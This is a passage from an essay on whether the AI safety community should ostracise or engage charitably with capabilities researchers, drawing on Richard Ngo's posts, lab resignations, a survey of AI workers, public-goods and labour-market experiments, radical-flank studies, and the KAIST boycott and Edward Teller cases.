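Ngo linked to the 2024 post in which he had started to think about this. He gave three reasons there why sorting research by its effects fails. Nobody can predict those effects well, because important discoveries tend to be useful in many ways. Experts who disagree about how AI might go wrong also disagree about which effects are good. And most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities, since it improves performance on some narrow task and is unlikely to generalise. Ngo called this applications research and thought ignoring it made popular counts of capabilities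 researchers very misleading.

He proposed sorting research by its approach instead. In his view, work is more valuable for alignment if it addresses the worst things a model might do rather than its average performance, and if it tries to understand what happens inside the model rather than only changing or measuring its behaviour. He placed his central examples on a grid formed by these two scales.

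| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling up models | Training on human ratings | Resisting deliberate attacks |
| Science of behaviour | Studying how training works | Helping people check work they couldn't judge alone | Controlling AI that may be untrustworthy |
| Science of cognition | Finding human concepts in a model | Reverse-engineering a model's workings | Mathematical theory of agents |

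Ngo defined capabilities research as work close to the top left corner and alignment research as work close to the bottom right. Everything in between is a matter of degree, and he called the exact placement of each field subjective. A reader of his post agreed that much research inevitably serves both purposes, but thought that some approaches are often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. People can therefore say which of two projects is worse even if they can't say where capabilities research begins.

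A host would find it hard to turn the grid into a rule. Someone who trains larger models is clearly in one corner, but someone who trains models on human ratings is in the middle of the top row, and the salespeople agrippa complained about may not be on the grid at all. The lack of a sharp line doesn't excuse the clear cases, though.

*Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that even a technical advance in alignment can do harm, depending on who gets the idea and what they do with it. By that reasoning, the same paper might deserve praise if it came from a university and suspicion if it came from a lab racing to release its next model.

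Researchers often defend mixed work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. An Effective Altruism Forum note gives an arithmetical reason to doubt this. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can share 900 of them, so 180 researchers would finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. A project could set alignment back even if it saved 400 person-years of the shared work, which looks like a great success. If it also brought dangerous AI forward from 25 years away to 23, there would no longer be time to finish the four long problems, and the shared work it saved was never the obstacle.

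### How safety research became the product

Ngo explained his change of mind in a series of posts. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he argued that alignment researchers had done much to advance AI over the previous decade, and that the community's charity had kept it from noticing. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer. Christiano and others worked on it at OpenAI as a step towards supervising AI smarter than its supervisors. OpenAI then used it to make language models pleasant to talk to.

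According to Ngo, ChatGPT grew out of a project called WebGPT, which several alignment-minded researchers had joined because they thought a model that could look things up online would be more honest. ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the human feedback but dropped the browsing. Its release drew many billions of dollars into the field.

The other labs followed a similar path. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led work on a version trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described training a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objected that the company was building an assistant in order to have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer.

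Christiano has argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success, because training on good example conversations would have had much the same effect. Ngo countered with OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model over 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. Beth Barnes replied that the result was probably exaggerated, since OpenAI had trained the model to please the people who then judged it. Ngo thought his point still held, and he may be right, but the comparison can't show how popular a chatbot without RLHF would have been.

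Ngo's history also changes the argument about replaceability. The ChatGPT team could say that somebody else would soon have released something similar. Ngo answers that the people most likely to do so were also researchers who said they cared about alignment and were making the same excuse. Suppose three labs are each about three months from releasing a chatbot. Each can truthfully say that holding back would barely delay the technology. If all three held back, the delay might be years. In the 2022 calculation, each researcher's replaceability would be close to 1, but the replaceability of the community as a whole would be much lower.

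Ngo described a similar excuse about overhangs, which are stocks of unused resources, such as computer chips, that could allow a sudden jump in progress. Safety researchers argued that faster progress now would use these up gradually, making later progress slower and less dangerous. Different people applied this argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness, each assuming that something else would hold AI back. Ngo pointed out that if they all succeeded, nothing would be left to hold it back.

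Ngo blamed all this partly on fear of criticising powerful people and partly on strong norms of charity, which kept the community from establishing who was reasoning honestly. His best evidence is his own behaviour. He reread an old forum post that criticised the community's silence about AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also remembered hearing Altman argue that faster progress would reduce a future overhang of computing power, and avoiding the thought that Altman might not mean it. He did not decide that he had been misled until he heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

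These are a participant's recollections, and he infers other people's motives from them. After readers produced more evidence, he withdrew his accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size. He also says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He argues instead that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power, and neither should a community that doesn't hold them to account.

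### Accountability, and the power to enforce it

Instead of adopting agrippa's proposal, Ngo wanted individuals to demand honest public conversations about what had gone wrong, and to use people's willingness to take part as a guide when deciding whom to work for, fund and associate with. He also wanted people to state the beliefs their choices depend on, and to say so publicly when those beliefs turn out false or they change their minds. He thought they should choose as if many others would copy them, and sometimes give up money, prestige or power.

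This norm is conditional and applies mainly to alignment researchers. Ngo holds them to account because he thinks they consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any comparable group. He assumes that nearly all capabilities researchers follow local incentives. agrippa had wanted to spare people with a safety purpose and shun the rest. Ngo came to share agrippa's distrust of charity but directed it at almost the opposite group.

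A researcher from ACS, a small alignment group, thought the norm would reward the wrong people. In early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them the equivalent of a pen and paper to think with. It published nothing about these ideas and went back to theory. The researcher wrote that nobody gives credit for steps not taken, and that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left on principle and became a well-known critic. The researcher thought a wiser Kokotajlo who had never joined would have gone unnoticed.

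Another commenter, who could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, found it absurd to want the money if it meant a greater chance of dying. The ACS researcher doubted that most people could keep thinking this way for long. In the researcher's experience, people's beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, so they rarely decide to help kill everyone for money, and more intelligent people just find better excuses. The researcher concluded that changing the incentives was better than relying on sacrifice. Ngo replied that he was trying to improve a few leaders, whose example would make it easier for everyone else.

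If the ACS researcher is right, the community's approval matters most before people take a job, when they can still see the choice clearly. The researcher's view also suggests that giving more approval and secure salaries to people who turned the labs down does more good than withdrawing approval from lab staff.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, questions whether the community could have held anyone to account. Its author thought the safety side had won only two of the main internal battles at OpenAI, the one that ended with Musk's departure and the one over turning OpenAI into a fully commercial company. The second ended in a compromise after pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates, advocacy groups and two state attorneys general. The author also noted that the leading labs had only a small advantage. On an index of AI capabilities, Meta's best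 open model in July 2024 was one point behind Anthropic's, and a year later xAI's was one point behind OpenAI's. Demands that bind only the three friendliest labs would leave such rivals free to overtake them.

The author's own suggestion depends on what share of a lab's workforce is safety-minded. If safety-minded staff need to be half of the workforce to win a dispute and are only 5%, they should focus on recruiting and persuading. If they are close to half, they should organise a pledge that takes effect once enough colleagues have signed it.

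### Leaving, signing and keeping quiet

Lab employees Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic later that year. A resignation by itself is consistent with both norms. Supporters of ostracism can say that disapproval makes a lab job harder to keep, and supporters of charity can say that people leave when friends outside have stayed close enough to persuade them. A resignation would be evidence for ostracism only if the person had lost friends or standing beforehand and left because of it.

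Ngo wrote in *What just happened?* that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to start pushing the frontier. He took this as a sign that staff had got used to each small change. But some may have agreed with the decision, as several people outside the company did.

In the statement on pacing AI development that Clark published, leaders spoke up without leaving their companies, which is part of what the commenter on Greenblatt's post asked of them. The statement also gives some support to the charity norm, since the community had stayed on good terms with the signatories. But the signatories asked for much less than the halt that Soares wanted researchers to call for, and their companies could keep competing in the meantime.

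Most people who work on AI may be keeping some concerns to themselves. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported a survey by Movchan Agency, which published the results on its own blog. The headline figure is that 82% of AI workers have stayed quiet about safety, but the survey answer covered any safety, capability or accuracy concern that respondents had kept quiet about in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Someone who once felt it was too risky to mention a chatbot's arithmetic errors would count. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier labs, so the figure doesn't measure how many people at OpenAI or Anthropic are hiding fears of catastrophe.

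Among those who had stayed silent, 42% said they feared being blacklisted by the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity. Both are penalties that employers impose on critics. The safety community can't remove these penalties by being kinder to lab staff, but shunning them would add another, leaving a worried engineer with no group in which speaking up is safe. Supporters of ostracism could answer that people respond to penalties, as the survey shows, and that all the current penalties discourage speaking up.

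In the same survey, 72% of respondents said they would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities. If the share is similar inside the labs, many employees are keeping quiet among colleagues who agree with them. A pledge kept secret until enough people have signed would suit them better than another appeal to individual courage, because nobody would have to speak first.

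## What experiments and past cases show about exclusion

Many respondents in the Movchan survey said that fear of being blacklisted had kept them quiet. The choice between charity and ostracism depends partly on whether the threat of exclusion improves people's conduct and what happens to those who are excluded anyway. These things are hard to learn from a survey, but economists and psychologists have tested parts of them in experiments, mostly with students and small sums of money.

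### Expulsion by vote

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, recruited 128 Brown University undergraduates to play a public goods game, in which the group does best if everyone contributes but each player earns more by contributing nothing. They played in groups of 16 for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 10 experimental dollars and chose how much to keep and how much to put in a shared account. Each dollar in the account paid 20 cents to every member of the group, for a total of $3.20. Each player earned $32 a round if everyone gave everything and $10 if nobody gave anything. A player who kept everything while the other 15 gave everything earned $40.

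When players had no way to expel anyone, their contributions fell from 67% of their money in the first round to 31% in the third and 8% in the last.

In the other version, players saw what everyone had contributed and could then vote to remove someone. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player spent the remaining rounds in a second group. Members of that group received only $5 each per round, and most soon stopped contributing. Each vote for a successful expulsion cost the voter 25 experimental cents. Among students who had just played without voting, contributions now started at 83% and reached almost 98% by the twelfth round. Other students played the voting version twice, and everyone still in the main group contributed everything for several rounds of the second game.

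The groups didn't need to expel many people. Groups that had just played without voting expelled an average of 4.5 of their 16 players, groups new to the game expelled 2.25, and groups that had already played once with voting expelled 1.25. Everyone could see how many votes each person had received, and players who received some votes but stayed in usually contributed more in the next round. Average earnings, including those of expelled players, were higher in every game with voting than in any game without it. This supports agrippa's view that the threat of shunning can account for most of its effect on behavior.

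But there was no vote after the last round, and contributions fell sharply as soon as the threat of expulsion was gone. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggested that the threat had kept players from learning to trust each other. Similarly, an engineer who turned down an AI lab only to keep their friends might accept the next offer after moving to another city.

Expulsion was permanent in this game. In later experiments with temporary exclusion, the threat also generally raised contributions, and longer exclusions worked better. So a group can deter people without offering a way back, although the warning votes in the first game gave low contributors a chance to change before they were expelled.

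The game differs most from the AI case in how much of a person's income the group controlled. A player who left a fully cooperating group went from $32 a round to about $5, while an engineer who is no longer invited to parties still earns a lab salary. If the second group had paid $50 a round, low contributors would have had a reason to get themselves expelled. Players also knew exactly what everyone had contributed and what counted as contributing, whereas people in the AI dispute disagree about both.

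### When groups punish the wrong people

A few of the Brown students voted to expel generous players, but they never persuaded half the group. Everyone expelled was either the lowest contributor or the second lowest, expelled at the same time as the lowest. But social exclusion rarely involves a vote. One person can stop inviting another, or denounce them online, without anyone else's agreement.

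In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran an experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities in which players could punish each other individually. Groups of four played for ten rounds, and each player received 20 tokens per round to keep or put into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member. In one version, players could then pay one token to take three from another player, who wasn't told who did it.

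Players in every city punished people who contributed less than they did. In some cities they also punished people who contributed as much or more, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, and common in Muscat and Athens. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
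| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The chance to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the statistical evidence was weak in some of those 11. It made no significant difference in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions.

Revenge was probably one cause of antisocial punishment. The more punishment players received in one round, the more they punished cooperative players in the next. They couldn't see who had punished them, but generous players were the most likely suspects. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that punishment benefits a group only when strong norms of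 cooperation support it.

Their estimates also suggest how accurate punishment has to be. Each point of punishment aimed at low contributors was associated with a rise of about 0.5 tokens in a group's average contribution, while each point of antisocial punishment was associated with a fall of between 1.3 and 2.2 tokens, depending on whether the analysis allowed for differences between cities. If these were causal effects, punishment would do no good overall once about 19% to 28% of it hit the wrong people. These correlations come from a simple game and can't be carried over to AI, but they show why it matters that people can't agree on who counts as a capabilities researcher.

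The AI dispute also lacks the agreed standard that the game had. Barnett thinks he is helping humanity by speeding up AI, so if people shun him for it, he can see that as punishment for cooperating. Those who punish others can also face a penalty themselves. When Elmore called Barnett a traitor, Nanda said it lowered his opinion of her, not of Barnett. Elmore made the accusation under her own name, so people who resented it knew whom to blame, whereas players in the experiment were anonymous and could not direct revenge at the person who had punished them.

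On the other hand, much of the safety community lives in places more like Boston than Muscat, and students in Boston used punishment very effectively to increase cooperation. This favours ostracism when nearly everyone agrees that a person has done wrong.

### Who takes a condemned job

Disapproval can also discourage people from taking a job in the first place. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) tested whether employers have to pay more for work that people consider immoral, and whether the workers who accept it care less about morality.

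Researchers asked people in Switzerland to rate how moral or immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with wages from 2010 to 2016. Poorly rated industries included weapons manufacture, tobacco wholesale and lending. Hourly pay was 7% to 15% higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality, depending on which industries the researchers included and who rated them. They adjusted for differences such as workers' age and experience, but lenders may still pay well for reasons unrelated to their reputation.

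The researchers set up a small labour market with 240 students in Zurich to isolate the effect of immorality. The students first played a game in which they could lie for money at the expense of another participant and a charity. The 27.5% who lied for their own gain are called "less scrupulous" here, and the rest "scrupulous". The students then competed for jobs in groups of six over 15 rounds, each stating the wage they would accept. Everyone could see photographs of the others in their group and which jobs they had taken.

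Some groups of students competed for a harmless job, giving honest advice to a client. Others competed for a dishonest job, recommending the one option out of ten that paid the client nothing and reduced a donation for children's malaria treatment, while claiming it would do the most good. Scrupulous students applied for the dishonest job 62% of the time, and less scrupulous students 91% of the time. In an average round, about 50% of the scrupulous students and 76% of the less scrupulous students held the dishonest job. The two kinds of student behaved alike when the job was harmless.

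The dishonest job paid an average of 2.58 Swiss francs more per round, a large premium given that the wage for the harmless job settled at about 2.90 francs. The premium didn't shrink as students watched others earn high wages from work they had refused. Firms also filled about 1.2 fewer dishonest jobs per round, so the refusals reduced the harm. This supports the hope that individual refusals can slow AI when labs have trouble replacing people.

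Schneider and colleagues also mention anecdotal evidence from companies. Facebook reportedly struggled to attract top talent after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused Facebook users' data, and tobacco companies have told shareholders that their image makes recruitment harder.

### Refusing when somebody else will do it

A second experiment tested the harder case, in which refusing a job changes nothing because someone else takes it. The researchers recruited 354 students and guaranteed that people or, if necessary, computer workers would fill four jobs in each market every round. In the immoral version, a worker had to select a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans in a later survey. The worker also moved money from Everytown, a charity that campaigns for gun safety, to the National Rifle Association, which opposes gun regulation.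 A worker could pay 0.2 francs to reduce this transfer from 0.6 francs to 0.4.

Defenders of inside influence describe a similar situation, in which staying out doesn't prevent the work and a person who takes the job can make it less harmful. A student who cared only about the result should have been as willing to take this job as a similar one that moved money the other way.

Scrupulous students avoided the immoral job anyway. They were about 21 percentage points less likely than less scrupulous students to have it, and those who applied asked for higher wages. The job paid about half a franc more than the moral and neutral ones. One participant left the session for moral reasons, knowing that this would not change the donations and would forfeit substantial earnings.

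So people may avoid condemned work because they don't want to be part of it, even when they could do some good there. This supports Alexander's argument that shame drives out the most careful people first. It also supports his assumption that careful people behave differently once hired, since across the moral and immoral jobs, scrupulous workers chose the more generous transfer 40% of the time, compared with 16% for less scrupulous workers.

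At those rates, a scrupulous worker in the immoral job would move 0.52 francs on average, and a less scrupulous one would move 0.568 francs, or about 9% more. By the 2022 calculation, taking the job would do less harm than refusing it only if others would otherwise have done at least 92% of the work. The experiment set that share at 100%. A safety researcher who can stop a dangerous release may have far more influence than a student who can move 0.2 francs less. But the example shows that, to justify taking the job, a scrupulous person needs either considerable influence or strong reason to believe that others would do nearly all the work anyway.

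Workers in the immoral job paid to reduce its harm 34% of the time, while workers in the moral job paid to increase its benefit 17% of the time. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected less scrupulous people to do more of the immoral work. The immoral job's higher wages may have made generosity easier to afford, and when the researchers allowed for wages, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Some workers may also have been trying to make up for taking the job. If lab staff do the same, a lab's staff could become less scrupulous overall but still include many people who want to reduce the harm the lab does.

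These experiments measured reluctance to do immoral work, not fear of losing friends. The photographs put little social pressure on students, since very few were likely to know each other. Participants also didn't need to be persuaded that harming a malaria charity is bad, whereas many capabilities researchers think their work is good. A scrupulous engineer who believes that AI will cure diseases may be especially keen to join a lab. Stigma would then select for confidence in AI as well as indifference to morality.

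### Where excluded people go

Several people in the AI debate feared that ostracism would push capabilities researchers further away. The psychologists Andrew Hales and Kipling Williams tested a related idea, that exclusion makes people more open to extreme groups. Williams's theory holds that exclusion threatens basic needs such as belonging and control, and that people then look for other ways to meet them. Extreme groups may appeal to excluded people because they offer clear rules and a strong sense of membership.

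*Marginalized Individuals and Extremism* (Hales and Williams, 2018) reports two experiments using Cyberball, an online game in which participants think they are throwing a ball to two other people. The other players are computer programs that either include the participant throughout or stop throwing them the ball after a few throws. In one experiment, somebody then approached participants about a campaign for lower tuition fees that blockaded the campus and disrupted classes. Participants rated on a ten-point scale how open they were to attending one of its meetings, as Hales explained in Neuroscience News' *Probing the Pain of Ostracism*. Excluded participants were more open to attending than included ones. In the other experiment, excluded participants were more open to joining a gang.

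The effect didn't appear every time. In his master's thesis, *Ostracism and Interest in Extreme Groups*, Hales (2014) reported that exclusion made no difference in an attempt to repeat the result without personal contact. He suggested that people may need to have met a member of the group first. A survey in the thesis found that people who often felt ostracized were more interested in the Westboro Baptist Church and Scientology, but also in Alcoholics Anonymous. Excluded people may therefore be looking for any group that will accept them, including a helpful one.

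Being willing to attend a meeting after a few minutes of an online game is very different from changing one's career. A shunned engineer also still has colleagues, and probably other friends. But if personal contact matters, colleagues who think the worry about AI is silly are well placed to win over an engineer who no longer hears from worried friends. This fits the warning from experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted that lab employees' views can drift towards those of the people around them.

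Exclusion can also make people more helpful if they think helping will get them back into the group. So a person with a realistic chance of being forgiven has more reason to change than one who has been told the friendship is over for good.

### What a radical faction does for a moderate one

Harsh criticism may also affect onlookers. Elmore's refusal to befriend lab staff could make a safety group that talks to labs look reasonable, or it could make everyone who worries about AI look hostile. Researchers who study social movements call the first a positive radical flank effect and the second a negative one.

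*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes experiments on climate and animal advocacy. Participants identified more with a moderate group, and supported it more, when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. The moderates looked less extreme by comparison. Radical tactics such as destroying property produced this effect, but radical aims did not.

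The last finding limits how much the study supports ostracism. Refusing to befriend an engineer is unusual but much milder than destroying property, and a permanent ban on AGI is a radical aim. A moderate safety group might gain little from existing alongside people who shun engineers or call for a ban.

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, ran two similar experiments, one with 485 participants in the United Kingdom and one with 455 in the United States. Participants read an invented newspaper article about a protest over university catering or fracking. In the British experiment, a radical flank increased support for moderates. In the American experiment, it reduced support for the radicals, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted most strongly to the tactics. The last finding is relevant to the dispute over AI capabilities work because many onlookers already worry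 about AI.

Extreme protest can also damage the wider cause. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Feinberg, Willer and a colleague ran six experiments on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion. People identified less with a cause after learning of protests that were highly disruptive or harmful to others.

These results are compatible because a radical group may make people like its movement less while making the movement's moderates look better than they would beside other moderates. The moderates benefit only if onlookers can tell the two groups apart. That may be difficult in AI safety, where someone can campaign outside a lab and go to a party with safety researchers on the same day. Grace's suggestion that people with no ties to the labs should do the criticising would also help onlookers distinguish the groups.

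All these experiments measured bystanders' opinions, but the argument over ostracism is largely about how it affects the people ostracized. Public disapproval could win votes for a law and still make a lab's engineers less willing to talk.

### KAIST and Edward Teller

Scientists have sometimes excluded each other over weapons research, with very different results. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI research with Hanwha Systems, a defence company. That April more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott in an open letter organised by Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist. They said they wouldn't visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

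The president, Sung-Chul Shin, quickly answered that KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons. The organisers called off the boycott within a week.

The boycotters got the promise they had asked for, but it's hard to know whether they changed any research. Shin presented his answer as existing policy, and the centre stayed open. The boycott may have stopped a future weapons project, or it may only have drawn a public promise not to do something that nobody at KAIST had planned. Even so, critics can cite the promise if the university later breaks it.

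Fellow physicists shunned Edward Teller for much longer. He had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 he testified at the hearing on whether J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, should keep his security clearance. Teller didn't call Oppenheimer disloyal, but said he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands. Oppenheimer lost his clearance, and many physicists blamed Teller. At Los Alamos that summer, an old friend refused to shake his hand.

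Teller lost friends he cared about but kept his influence. He had helped found a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, and directed it from 1958 to 1960. He opposed the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and in the 1980s he promoted missile defence to President Reagan's administration. The physicists who shunned him didn't control his laboratory's funding or his access to politicians.

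The signers of the KAIST boycott letter said they would end the boycott if the university met a specific demand, which it could do in a day. Teller's former friends were reacting to testimony he couldn't take back, and there was nothing they agreed he could do to regain their goodwill. KAIST also needed its critics, because a research university depends on foreign collaborators and a good reputation, whereas Teller could replace his critics with generals, officials and politicians.

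Exclusion may have made Teller more dependent on those new allies, as the theory behind the Cyberball experiments would predict. But he had supported the hydrogen bomb and helped found Livermore before the hearing, so he might have followed much the same path even if he had kept all his friends.

The KAIST demand was also easy to meet, because a university can give up one kind of weapon and keep nearly all of its research. A frontier lab that agreed to stop training larger models would give up much of its business. A similar boycott of the labs would probably work better with a smaller request, such as releasing former staff from secrecy agreements. The labs would still have to need the people boycotting them, and in that respect a company with billions of dollars and powerful political allies is more like Teller than KAIST.

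We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most. KAIST was an institution that wanted to end an embarrassing story, while Teller was a man whose friends felt betrayed. Teller's case is more like ending friendships with lab staff, and the KAIST boycott is more like researchers refusing to work with a company.

### Evidence from AI researchers themselves

The KAIST signers were AI researchers, so the boycott is direct evidence that people in the field will sometimes refuse to work with colleagues and that an institution will respond. It doesn't show how an individual researcher chooses a job, and neither do the laboratory studies above, because they tested students and members of the public.

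The AI researchers quoted in this dispute give differing accounts of how social pressure affects people in their field. The former lab employee who commented on the 4chan letter believed that researchers care a great deal about social feedback from their own profession. Barak said that Miller's thread made him less willing to deal with people who held such views. Ngo remembered that fear of alienating OpenAI had affected his judgement, which suggests that social pressure works but that in his case it protected the lab. None of them could compare what they did with what they would have done under the other norm.

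An experiment could ask AI researchers to choose between pairs of imaginary job offers that differ in salary, the employer's safety record and how many of their friends disapprove. Their choices would show how much pay they say they would give up to avoid disapproval. To test whether hostility alienates them, an experimenter could randomly show them a friendly or a hostile version of the same argument about risk, then ask whether they would attend a talk by a safety researcher. If 50% would go after the friendly version and 40% after the hostile one, the experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. People don't always do what they say they will, so it would also help to record who came to the talk.
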